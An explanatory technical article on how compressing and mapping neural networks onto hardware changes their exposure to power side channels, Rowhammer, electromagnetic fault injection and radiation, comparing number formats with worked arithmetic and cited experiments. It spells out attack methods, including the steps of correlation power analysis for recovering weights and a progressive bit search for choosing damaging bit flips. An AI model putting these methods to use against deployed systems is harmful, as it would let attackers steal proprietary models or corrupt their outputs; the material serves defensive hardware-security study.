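# How Compression and Accelerator Mapping Change a Neural Network's Exposure to Side Channels and Fault Injection

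## What happens to a model between training and deployment, and how can hardware expose it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. Before a trained network runs in a product, engineers almost always shrink it to fit the memory and power budget of a camera, phone or server, then translate it into instructions for a particular chip. This compressed, compiled and scheduled version is the model's deployed form, and its security can differ from that of the trained model.

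Hardware can expose a model to two kinds of attack. Side-channel attacks use information that escapes through timing, power use, electromagnetic emissions, cache state or memory traffic while the chip operates normally. Fault injection attacks deliberately cause a hardware error, such as a flipped bit or a skipped instruction. *Electromagnetic fault injection* (Moro, Dehbaoui and colleagues, 2013) classes side-channel attacks as passive and fault attacks as active. Both depend on details that a mathematical description of the network leaves out, such as which memory cells hold which bits and the order in which the chip performs operations.

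### One classifier, step by step

The image classifier in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a test suite for very small devices, is a convenient example. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and gives a probability for each of ten classes. *An Empirical Study of Low Precision Quantization for TinyML* (2022) lists the layers of a similar network: one convolution, three residual blocks, an averaging step and a final layer that produces the ten scores. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and sums the products at each position. A residual block is a pair of convolutions with a shortcut around them. Each convolution outputs a stack of images called channels, with 16 at the start of the network and 64 at the end.

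The network has 77,360 weights, and processing one image takes about 12.5 million multiply-accumulate operations (multiplications whose results are added to a running sum). Both counts include a 1-by-1 convolution on the shortcut wherever the shape changes. The weights take up about 309 kilobytes in 32-bit floating point.

Suppose the engineer first applies structured pruning, which removes whole channels or blocks and leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network. Removing 32 of the 64 channels between the two convolutions of the last block eliminates 27,648 weights. This cuts the network's weights by 36 per cent but its arithmetic by only 14 per cent, because the last block works on an image that has already shrunk to 8 by 8.

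Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position. This alone saves no memory or computation, because the zeros are still stored and a simple program still multiplies by them. The saving comes from a compressed format, such as the one *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes, which keeps the nonzero values in one array and their positions in another. If half of the example's weights are zero, and the format uses one byte per nonzero weight and one position bit per original weight, storage falls from 77,360 bytes to 48,350. Of these, 9,670 bytes hold positions, a kind of data the trained model did not have.

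Quantisation then stores weights in fewer bits, and usually also the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The common scheme goes back to *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), which aimed at mobile processors. In the notation of Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, it is

q = round(r/S) + Z

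where r is the real value, q its integer code, S the scale and Z the zero-point, the code that stands for exactly zero. The approximate value comes back as S(q − Z). Take a layer whose largest weight has magnitude 0.635. Dividing by 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer, gives S = 0.005. With Z = 0, a weight of 0.212 becomes round(42.4) = 42, which stands for 0.210. Rounding never costs more than half a scale step, here 0.0025, but the converter clips any value beyond the ends of the range, and clipping can cost more.

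The zero-point is useful for activations. Many layers end in ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a signed range centred on zero would waste half its codes. With S = 0.02 and Z = −128, the codes from −128 to 127 cover 0 to 5.1. Zero needs an exact code because, as *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains, convolutions pad the borders of an image with zeros, and an inexact zero would add an error at every border. For weights, *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) recommends omitting the zero-point. A nonzero one adds a term that depends on the input, so the chip must recompute it for every image.

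The arithmetic changes along with the storage. The chip multiplies integer codes and adds the products in a wide register, commonly of 32 bits. A 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products, each as large as 16,384, so the total can pass nine million, far more than 16 bits can hold. To bring the sum back to 8 bits, the chip multiplies it by the weight scale times the input scale, divided by the output scale. *Trained Quantization Thresholds for Accurate and Efficient Fixed-Point Inference* (2019) shows how to do this without floating point, by writing the factor as a number between 0.5 and 1 followed by a right shift. With scales of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.04, the factor is 0.0025, or 0.64 shifted right by eight bits. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, usually stay in 32 bits because they go straight into the wide register. They are one example of a high-precision tensor,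 a small array that keeps a wide format inside a quantised model.

Some models called "quantised" work differently. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes the tool HEEPstor, which stores weights as 8-bit integers and leaves activations in floating point.

*Deep Microcompression* (2026) reports results for pruning and quantisation together on another small image classifier. The weights shrank from 148,242 bytes to 16,384 and the multiply-accumulate operations fell from 392,040 to 131,040, while accuracy dropped from 99.42 to 98.17 per cent. One inference took 5.58 seconds before compression and 2.80 after, but the two versions ran on different chips, so the times do not isolate the effect of compression.

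Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations into one. The first layer of the example produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values, one byte each after quantisation. If the convolution and its ReLU run separately, the chip writes those bytes, reads them back and writes them again. A fused operation applies ReLU while each value is still in a register, which saves 32,768 bytes of memory traffic per image. Converters also fold batch normalisation, a per-channel rescaling left over from training, into the convolution before it by multiplying each channel's weights by that channel's factor and adjusting its bias. The traffic saved can be small. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) reports a saving of 1.792 kilobytes for a network called Dronet. Folding also matters to an attacker who wants the weights, because the numbers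 in memory are no longer the ones that training produced.

Compilation turns the resulting graph of operations into code and data for a chip. TensorFlow Lite, a widely used framework for small devices, plans its memory use in advance, and Breier and colleagues note that this makes the program a predictable target for faults. The compiler may also rearrange the network. In *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025), conversion for the chip's neural accelerator restructured some layers, and the model was stored as fixed arrays in flash memory.

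The last step is mapping, which means choosing how to fuse, order, split and place the operations on the chip's compute units and memory. A layer too large for on-chip memory has to run in pieces, called tiles. The survey describes a code generator called Autotiler that cuts layers to fit and schedules the transfers in advance, with spare buffers so that data can move while the chip computes. If it cut the example's first layer into four strips of eight rows, each inner strip would need ten rows of input, because the 3-by-3 window reaches one row past each edge. The chip would read some rows twice, and its memory traffic would repeat in a pattern that depends on the layer's dimensions.

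Accelerators also work in parallel. An array of 64 processing elements, the small units that multiply and accumulate, could in principle finish the 12.5 million operations in about 195,000 clock cycles, while a core that does one operation per cycle needs 12.5 million. Real arrays take longer when they wait for data or a layer does not fill them. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), which ran small 8-bit classifiers on two microcontrollers, shows how much these choices matter. An additional training stage changed the weights, but time and energy on one of the chips stayed within preset bounds in the main comparison, though a few small differences elsewhere remain unexplained. Model size, memory placement, one chip's limited flash and the way the low-level routines were built determined the time and energy used.

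### How each format arranges its bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a fraction that sets its digits. Its value is (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.fraction, with a bias of 127 in FP32 and BF16 and of 15 in FP16. The integer formats use two's complement, in which the top bit is worth −128 in INT8 and −8 in INT4.

| Format | Bit fields | Range | The weight 0.212 in this format |
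|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction | about ±3.4 × 10^38 | 0.212, to about seven digits |
| FP16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | ±65,504 | 0 01100 1011001001, or 0.21204 |
| BF16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction | about ±3.4 × 10^38 | 0 01111100 1011001, or 0.21191 |
| INT8 | 8 bits, two's complement | −128 to 127 | 00101010, code 42, or 0.210 |
| INT4 | 4 bits, two's complement | −8 to 7 | 0010, code 2, or 0.181 (S = 0.0907) |

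BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 fraction bits cut off, so it keeps the range but loses precision. Integer formats differ more from floating-point ones, because each floating-point weight has its own exponent, while an integer weight's magnitude depends on a scale shared across its channel or layer. Quantisation therefore moves the information about magnitude from thousands of individual weights into a few scales.

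### What power and timing give away

Transistors draw much of their current when they switch, so the power a chip uses depends on the data passing through it. Attackers approximate that dependence using the Hamming weight of a value, which is the number of ones in its binary form, or the Hamming distance between two values, which is the number of bit positions in which they differ. The code 42 is 00101010 and has Hamming weight 3, −42 is 11010110 and has Hamming weight 5, and the distance between them is 6. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes both power models, in which leakage grows linearly with either the Hamming weight of a value or the Hamming distance between consecutive values. The distance model suits a register that overwrites one result with the next, and *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) applies it to the register inside each processing element.

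Even the choice between signed and unsigned integers changes these counts. In the nano-drone study, one toolchain stores activations as signed 8-bit integers and the other as unsigned ones. With a scale of 0.02, an activation of 1.0 is stored as 10110010 in the signed form (Z = −128) and 00110010 in the unsigned form (Z = 0), so its Hamming weight differs by one.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses such counts to recover a secret number. Brier and colleagues introduced it in cryptography in 2004, according to *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016). An attack on a weight works as follows.

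1. The attacker feeds the network many known inputs and records a trace of power use, or of electromagnetic emissions, for each.
2. For every candidate value of the weight, the attacker computes the intermediate result that each input would produce, typically the product of weight and input.
3. A power model, Hamming weight or Hamming distance, turns each of those results into a predicted power value.
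4. The attacker computes Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predictions and the measurements at each moment of the trace. The candidate with the highest absolute correlation is the best guess.

A small example shows how a wrong guess fails. If the weight is 42 and the inputs are 1, 3 and 5, the products are 42, 126 and 210, with Hamming weights 3, 6 and 4. The candidate 43 predicts 4, 2 and 6. Measurements that follow the first pattern correlate negatively with the second, even though the two weights are nearly equal. Other candidates, such as 21, are harder to rule out. The products of 21 are those of 42 shifted by one bit, so their Hamming weights are identical as long as no bits are lost. The study of processing elements reports the same kind of ambiguity for the distance model.

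Lee and colleagues also point out that CPA on weights assumes the attacker knows the architecture and inputs. Simple power analysis requires less knowledge, since the attacker uses the overall shape of a trace, including its peaks and repetitions, to infer properties such as the number of layers. Timing can also reveal individual values when a processor takes longer to handle some numbers than others, as certain microcontrollers do in floating-point operations. Accelerators mostly run fixed schedules without data-dependent branches, so their timing reveals coarser quantities, such as the number of cycles a whole layer takes.

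*SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of hardware attacks that reverse-engineer models and of the defences against them, finds that 81 per cent of the work concerns architecture and only 19 per cent concerns parameters. It also finds that 64 per cent deals with hardware that executes serially, although most current neural-network products run in parallel.

### What a hardware fault can do

A memory flip changes a stored bit, perhaps in a weight or a scale, and the change lasts until something rewrites that location. Since a deployed model normally only reads its weights, the error can affect every later input. An instruction skip changes what the program executes. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) models it as replacing one instruction with another that does nothing, an effect researchers have produced with clock, voltage and electromagnetic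 disturbances. In the classifier, skipping one addition loses one product, while a skip in the code that controls a loop could lose much of a layer. A transient computation error puts a wrong number into the calculation once, without changing the stored data or the program. A brief disturbance of the clock or supply voltage can cause this by making a circuit latch its result too early. *SNIFF* (2020) notes that hitting one exact bit is the most demanding kind of fault, so an attacker may have to accept a random change somewhere in a byte.

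Rowhammer flips bits in memory using software alone. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a small charge in a cell. It arranges the cells in rows and refreshes them periodically because the charge leaks. Repeatedly activating one row speeds up the leakage in its neighbours, and after enough activations between refreshes, some vulnerable cells flip (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026, *JENGA*). The number of activations needed has fallen as cells have shrunk. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power variety, and they also produced flips on a graphics card. Manufacturers respond with memory that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers have defeated several such schemes on DDR4 and DDR5. A newer standard counts activations for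 every row. Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system using it in 2025, but a year later Abgrall and colleagues describe it as present in recent commercial memory.

Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) sends a short current pulse through a coil held close to the chip. The changing magnetic field induces voltages in the chip's wiring, often through the closed package, which can flip bits in registers and memory or corrupt an instruction on its way to the processor. When Moro and colleagues repeated one pulse 10,000 times on the same load from flash memory, the correct value arrived in 60.1 per cent of runs and one particular wrong value in 27.4 per cent. They could not produce similar faults on loads from SRAM, the chip's working memory, so on that microcontroller at least, where a compiler places the weights would affect their exposure to this kind of fault. In *Characterizing the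 Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a commercial USB accelerator. Their pulses had no effect, degraded accuracy slightly, hung the device, or cut accuracy to below five per cent until someone reloaded the model. At sensitive spots, the severe accuracy loss occurred in 18 to 31 per cent of trials. Pulses could also cause it while the device sat idle with a model loaded, which suggests that they corrupted stored state rather than a single calculation.

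### Who attacks, and what for

An attacker may want the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), the weights, or the data that users submit. The architecture and weights are often expensive intellectual property. Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. User data can include sensitive material such as medical scans. The attacker may instead want to corrupt the outputs, either in general or by making the model give chosen inputs a chosen wrong label. These aims sometimes overlap, because an attacker can also learn about the weights by comparing correct outputs with faulty ones.

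Which attacks are feasible depends on the attacker's access. Someone with physical access to a device can attach a power probe, hold a coil over the chip or tap the connection between processor and memory, though tapping is much harder when both are enclosed in the same package. Someone who only runs a process on the same machine shares caches, memory and sometimes a power supply with the victim. This is enough access for Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary user privileges on a shared graphics card, with error correction switched off. Attackers can also measure power without a probe. Lee and colleagues describe attacks through software interfaces meant for power monitoring, and others through a sensor circuit on a shared FPGA, a chip that customers can rewire for their own designs. Another user of the same online service has the least access. That person runs no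 code on the machine and can only send requests and observe the replies and how long they take.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their position. Some fault attacks assume the attacker already has the victim model's weights, which is plausible if the weights are published but much less so if they are secret.

Stray neutrons, unstable power supplies and electromagnetic interference also corrupt data by accident, whatever the affected bits represent. The unpruned classifier has 618,880 weight bits in INT8. If every bit is equally likely to flip, an accidental flip hits the top bit of some weight one time in eight, and any particular bit one time in 618,880. An attacker who knows the weights and can steer the flip can pick the most harmful bit directly. Lee and colleagues stress that networks usually tolerate small random noise, except in the top exponent bits of floating-point numbers,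 so an effective attacker has to work out the worst case. This tolerance is limited, though, as they also cite an attack on an FPGA accelerator that significantly degraded accuracy by glitching 0.1 per cent of clock cycles, with no knowledge of the model.

In many physical attacks, the attacker has only partial control over which faults occur. Moro and colleagues could target a single instruction because their own test program signalled when to inject the fault. Kučerák and colleagues had no such signal and could not target a particular layer. They present their results as a description of how the device responds to faults, not as a forecast of its error rate in the field. An average over random bit flips is therefore a poor guide to what an informed attacker can do, and a few carefully chosen flips reveal little about how often a device will fail in ordinary use.

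## How much damage does one flipped bit do in each number format?

A flipped bit changes an integer weight by a fixed amount, but a flipped exponent bit in a floating-point weight multiplies or divides the value, sometimes by an enormous factor.

In FP32, a weight of 0.5 has an exponent field of 126, or 01111110, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11111110, or 254, and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The result is the same in BF16, which has the same exponent field. In FP16, the shorter field goes from 01110 (14) to 11110 (30), and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the same flip fills the exponent field with ones. All three formats reserve that pattern for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

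The damage from flipping an exponent bit also depends on the direction of the flip. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for correcting memory errors in neural networks, flipping exponent bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^(2^p), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor. For the eight exponent bits of BF16, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on up to 2^128. Most exponent bits of 0.5 are already ones, so flipping those shrinks the weight towards zero, a change of less than 0.5. Of the 32 possible single-bit flips of 0.5 in FP32, 31 change it by 1.0 or less, and 18 change it by less than 0.01.

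In INT8 with a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50, or 00110010. Flipping the sign bit gives 10110010, which is −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. This change of 1.28 is the largest any single flip can cause, because the sign bit has the largest place value, 128.

INT4 has 16 levels instead of 256, so it needs a scale of 0.16 to reach down to −1.28 as before. The nearest code to 0.5 is then 3 (0011), which represents 0.48. Flipping its sign bit gives −5 (1011), which represents −0.80, so the change is again 1.28. In a format with B bits, flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 2^(B−1) steps, and each step is the range divided by 2^B, so the change is half the range for any B. The exact change depends on the scale. Dividing the largest INT8 value, 1.27, by 7 would give a scale of 0.181 and a change of 1.45. The number of levels matters more for flips of the lowest bit, which change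 an INT4 weight by 0.16 and an INT8 weight by 0.01.

| Format | Most harmful flip | 0.5 becomes | Smallest change from any flip | Bits that cause the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.00000006 | 1 in 32 |
| BF16 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.004 | 1 in 16 |
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 32,768 | 0.0005 | 1 in 16 |
| INT8 (S = 0.01) | sign bit | −0.78 | 0.01 | 1 in 8 |
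| INT4 (S = 0.16) | sign bit | −0.80 (from 0.48) | 0.16 | 1 in 4 |

A bounded change can still matter. If activations reach 5.1, as in the earlier example, a weight that is wrong by 1.28 can shift a sum by up to 6.5. A convolution also reuses the weight at every position in the image, so the error spreads across a whole output channel. The chip then clips each result to the 8-bit output range, which limits the damage passed to the next layer. Floating-point arithmetic has no comparable limit. Multiplying 1.7 × 10^38 by an activation of 2 or more gives a result above the largest FP32 number, which becomes infinity.

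### How many weights are vulnerable

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues measured how single bit flips affected whole models, when researchers usually stored weights in FP32. They tested 19 floating-point models that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour images (CIFAR-10) or photographs in a thousand categories (ImageNet). They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could lower the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

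The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight digit models. Doing the same for VGG16, an ImageNet model with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet models they sampled 20,000 parameters at a time, flipped only the top exponent bit, and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images. They regard the ImageNet figures as conservative because this method ignores any harm from other bits.

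In 18 of the 19 models, between 40 and 51 per cent of parameters were vulnerable. Every model had at least one parameter in which a flipped bit could reduce accuracy by more than 90 per cent. The proportion was near half because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. A huge negative weight usually makes the sum negative, so the error does not reach the next layer, whereas the error from a huge positive weight does. The remaining model used PReLU, which lets negative values through, and 99 per cent of its parameters were vulnerable. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues compared flip directions, every harmful flip went from 0 to 1.

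These percentages are shares of parameters, not bits, and a vulnerable parameter may have only one dangerous bit out of 32. For VGG16, where 42.1 per cent of the sampled parameters were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues put the chance that a single blind flip does serious damage at 1.32 per cent or more. Repeated flips make damage more likely. In a simulation based on recorded Rowhammer flips from 12 memory set-ups, they let errors land anywhere in the memory of a program running VGG16. They did 25 runs for each set-up, with up to 300 attempts per run, and an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs damaged the model. The number ranged from one run in the least susceptible memory to 24 in the most susceptible. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, so in most cases wrong answers would have been the operator's only warning.

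Hong and colleagues also tested whether low precision helps. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, 49 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable in floating point, none after 8-bit quantisation, and 1 per cent when nearly all weights were either −1 or 1. In another digit model, keeping the weights in floating point but capping every activation at 6 reduced the vulnerable share from 50.2 to 1.4 per cent, which confirms that the size of the error was the problem. Both results come from tiny networks on an easy task. The zero for 8-bit weights means only that no single flip crossed the 10 per cent threshold, and several flips together might have.

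### What an average flip does

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the error to expect when every stored bit flips independently with probability p. For a sum of products with inputs x₁ to xₙ and B-bit integer weights, the expected squared error is close to

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

when flips are rare. The middle factor adds up the squares of the place values. It is 21,845 for eight bits and 85 for four, which seems to make INT4 about 257 times safer.

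That comparison is misleading for a quantised model, because the formula measures errors in integer codes. Multiplying by the square of the scale converts them to real values, which gives about 2.18 for both formats above (21,845 × 0.01² and 85 × 0.16²). An INT4 weight has half as many bits to flip, but an average flip changes it by 0.60, compared with 0.32 in INT8, and the two effects cancel. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision generally favours resilience, but by this arithmetic the benefit comes from switching from floating point to integers, and going from eight bits to four over the same range adds nothing.

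Averages are less useful for floating-point weights. One of the 32 possible bit flips can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, and that result dominates any mean. Bacellar and colleagues' formula for floating-point weights still leaves out infinities and NaNs, which are some of the most destructive outcomes.

A typical bit flip changes a weight more when the weight has fewer bits. More than half the possible flips of 0.5 in FP32 change it by less than 0.01, which is the smallest change possible in INT8. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for locating corrupted parts of language models, ran its experiments on an 8-bit model on the grounds that flips cause larger numerical changes at lower bit widths. But this does not hold for the worst flips, which account for most of the sudden failures that Hong and colleagues observed.

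The position of the flipped bit matters in language models too. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one fault per run into the weights or activations of three open-weight language models, across thirteen tasks. In FP16, flips in particular exponent bits caused the most severe corruption, and recovery from faults varied between formats. By the arithmetic above, BF16 should be the format most exposed to a random flip, since it has the huge range of FP32 and a flip is twice as likely to hit its top exponent bit as FP32's. Faults also did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token (a word or piece of a word) than later in the answer.

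### One magnetic pulse against four formats

Breier and colleagues compared formats using physical faults. They stored each of four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4. They divided the weights into segments of up to 4 MB, the capacity of a standalone memory chip, and disturbed the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse. They put one corrupted segment at a time into an otherwise intact model, which produced 352 corrupted models, and measured accuracy on 4,096 images. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1 per cent.

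Before any fault, the models ranked the correct category first for 67 to 76 per cent of images. Quantisation had lowered this top-1 accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The table gives top-1 accuracy after a pulse hit a segment near the front, middle or back of the network.

| Model and format | Segments | Before fault | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 INT8 | 3 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
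| ResNet-34 INT8 | 6 | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50 INT8 | 7 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50 INT4 | 4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11 FP32 | 127 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 FP16 | 64 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11 INT8 | 32 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11 INT4 | 16 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

Breier and colleagues left out the other eight combinations because accuracy was too low regardless of where the fault occurred. The excluded combinations include every floating-point ResNet, but also ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in INT4. The researchers conclude that integer formats resist these faults better and that INT8 offers the best balance of accuracy and resilience.

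The VGG-11 results support that conclusion. Corrupting a middle segment of the FP32 model, less than 1 per cent of its weights, reduced accuracy to below chance, while corrupting a middle segment of the INT8 model, about 3 per cent of its weights, made almost no difference. Because the INT8 model lost a larger share of its weights, segment size cannot explain the gap.

Size helps explain the gap between networks. The weights of ResNet-18 fill only three INT8 segments, so each pulse reached a segment holding about a third of the model. INT8 therefore gave this network very little protection, and accuracy fell to between 0.07 and 6.37 per cent. VGG-11 is much larger and accounts for 239 of the 352 corrupted models, so the overall results mostly reflect that network. The INT8 accuracy of around 70 per cent that Breier and colleagues highlight applies to faults in VGG-11's middle segments. Accuracy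 fell to 54.13 per cent with faults in its last segment and to 0.15 per cent with faults in its first.

The middle segments of VGG-11 are also unusual because they lie inside a single large layer. This is the network's first fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. With 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it holds about 103 million of the network's 133 million weights. A network without such a large layer may have no equally tolerant region. A fault at the front destroyed the model in every row of the table, whatever the format.

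A single pulse can also flip many bits. At the most sensitive spot on the chip, it corrupted about 15 per cent of the bytes, or roughly 600,000 in a full segment. The errors followed a regular pattern that recurred over several days and after the chip had lost power. The 352 models are therefore closer to one fault pattern applied in 352 places than to 352 independent trials. The formula of Bacellar and colleagues does not apply to such faults either, because it assumes independent flips, and they warn against using it for strongly correlated ones.

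The pulse's error pattern did less harm to integer weights than to floating-point ones. Many corrupted bytes became 0xFF (all ones) or 0xFE (all ones except the last bit). In FP32, four 0xFE bytes form a weight of about −1.7 × 10^38, and four 0xFF bytes form a NaN. In FP16, both patterns give NaN. In signed INT8, 0xFF means −1 and 0xFE means −2, which at a scale of 0.01 are weights of −0.01 and −0.02, close enough to zero to do little harm. INT4 weights also became −1 or −2.

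A different fault could reverse the ranking. If a pulse set every byte to 10000000, an INT8 weight would become −128, the most extreme value it can have. An FP32 weight, which has four bytes, would become about −10^−38, which is effectively zero. To judge how well each format resists a pulse, a designer would therefore need to know which values the particular chip's memory tends to produce when it is faulty.

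The experiment also tested faults only in stored weights. The models ran on a separate desktop graphics card, so the pulses could not disturb a calculation, skip an instruction or hang the system. Breier and colleagues chose a memory chip without error correction to isolate the effect of the number format. The accuracy figures therefore do not predict how a complete device would behave.

### Radiation tests

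Radiation causes untargeted faults, which researchers can test for in large numbers. For *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020) built two versions of a small digit classifier on an FPGA. One used full precision throughout, while the other restricted its convolution weights to −1 and 1 but kept its last layers at full precision. They injected about 11 million random faults into the FPGA's configuration memory, which defines the circuit, so the faults changed the hardware doing the calculations. They then estimated each design's cross section, a measure of how readily passing neutrons cause output errors.

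The partly binary network was 39 per cent less sensitive by this estimate. However, a larger share of its errors changed the predicted digit, 38 per cent compared with 26 per cent. Taken together, these figures mean only about 11 per cent fewer misclassifications from radiation. Much of the gain came from the smaller circuit. Binary weights need no multipliers, and they cut the convolutional part's use of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, by 41 per cent. Quantisation also lowered accuracy without faults from about 93 to 88 per cent. Neutrons rarely cause errors at sea level, so that loss mattered far more than radiation there.

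In a follow-up, *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of classifier under a real neutron beam in FP32, FP16 and INT8. They used a milder form of quantisation, which kept accuracy at 95 per cent in all three formats. The last column below is the product of the first two, scaled so that all output errors in FP32 equal 100.

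| Format | Output errors | Share that change the answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| FP16 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
| INT8 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

FP16 had fewer errors than FP32 but about twice as many wrong answers. Libano and colleagues attribute the extra wrong answers to FP16's larger share of sign and exponent bits, which make up 6 of its 16 bits, compared with 9 of 32 in FP32. INT8 had the fewest errors and the fewest wrong answers. Errors in FP32 were also more often small. When the researchers accepted outputs within 1 per cent of the correct value, errors fell by 43 per cent in FP32 and 8 per cent in FP16, but did not fall in INT8.

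All three designs ran the same very simple digit classifier. Libano and colleagues caution that more complex networks could behave differently, so the poor result for FP16 may not hold for larger models.

The beam tests also show the effect of circuit size separately from that of number format. Libano and colleagues built two INT8 versions on a newer FPGA, one with a single processing element per layer and one with as many as each layer could use. The larger design used 130 times the resources and was 133 times as likely to suffer an error, but the share of errors that changed the answer was nearly the same, at 16 and 17 per cent. It was also more than 1,000 times faster, so it completed over seven times as many correct runs between failures. Mapping the network onto more parallel hardware therefore increased its exposure per unit of time but reduced it per image processed.

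INT8 is the safest against untargeted faults of the formats compared on the same hardware. The evidence is strongest for single flips and for radiation on small FPGA designs. It is much weaker for large bursts of corruption, where INT8 did not protect ResNet-18 or the first layers of any network. INT4 has no arithmetic advantage over INT8 and did worse in the pulse tests, although each INT4 segment also held twice as many weights. These conclusions assume that the scale is uncorrupted, because a flip in that shared number changes every weight that depends on it.

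## Does quantisation stop an attacker who chooses where the flips land?

Quantisation protects a model much better against random flips than against chosen ones. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated both kinds in *Bit-Flip Attack*, using an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier also used in the pulse experiment above. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by 0.6 per cent. When they searched for the most damaging bits, a median of 13 flips out of 93.5 million bits cut accuracy from 69.5 per cent to below 0.2 per cent. Random guessing would score 0.1 per cent. Later attacks have needed fewer flips or much less knowledge of the model.

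### Progressive bit search

Testing every bit would take 93.5 million evaluations to choose the first flip alone, so Rakin and colleagues used gradients to narrow the choice. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the model's loss, a measure of its error, rises as the weight increases. The attacker uses gradients to raise the loss, whereas training uses them to lower it. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of inputs, here 256 images, but not the correct labels, because the attacker can measure the loss against the intact model's own outputs.

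In an integer format, a bit's gradient is the weight's gradient times the scale times the bit's place value. For example, the weight of 0.5 from the comparison of formats has the INT8 code 50 (00110010) at a scale of 0.01. If its gradient is −2, the loss rises as the weight falls. The top bit has a place value of −128, so its gradient is −128 × 0.01 × −2 = 2.56, and flipping it from 0 to 1 should raise the loss by about that much. If the weight's gradient were +2, the same flip would lower the loss. The attacker's best choice would then be the next bit down, which has a place value of 64 and should raise the loss by 1.28.

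The search repeats the following steps.

1. Run the batch through the model and compute the gradient of every weight bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, provided that flipping it would raise the loss.
3. Flip each layer's candidate temporarily, measure the loss that results, and restore the bit.
4. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the candidate that raised the loss most.
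5. Start again with the damaged model.

The third step is necessary because a gradient is only accurate for small changes, and flipping a top bit is a large one. Repeating the steps also matters, because each flip changes the gradients of the remaining bits. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a language model with eight billion weights. Two rounds of ten flips severely damaged the model, but 20 or even 50 flips chosen in a single round did not.

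Rakin and colleagues also varied the number of bits per weight in four small classifiers. The table gives the median number of flips, over five trials, needed to bring accuracy on ten classes below 11 per cent.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

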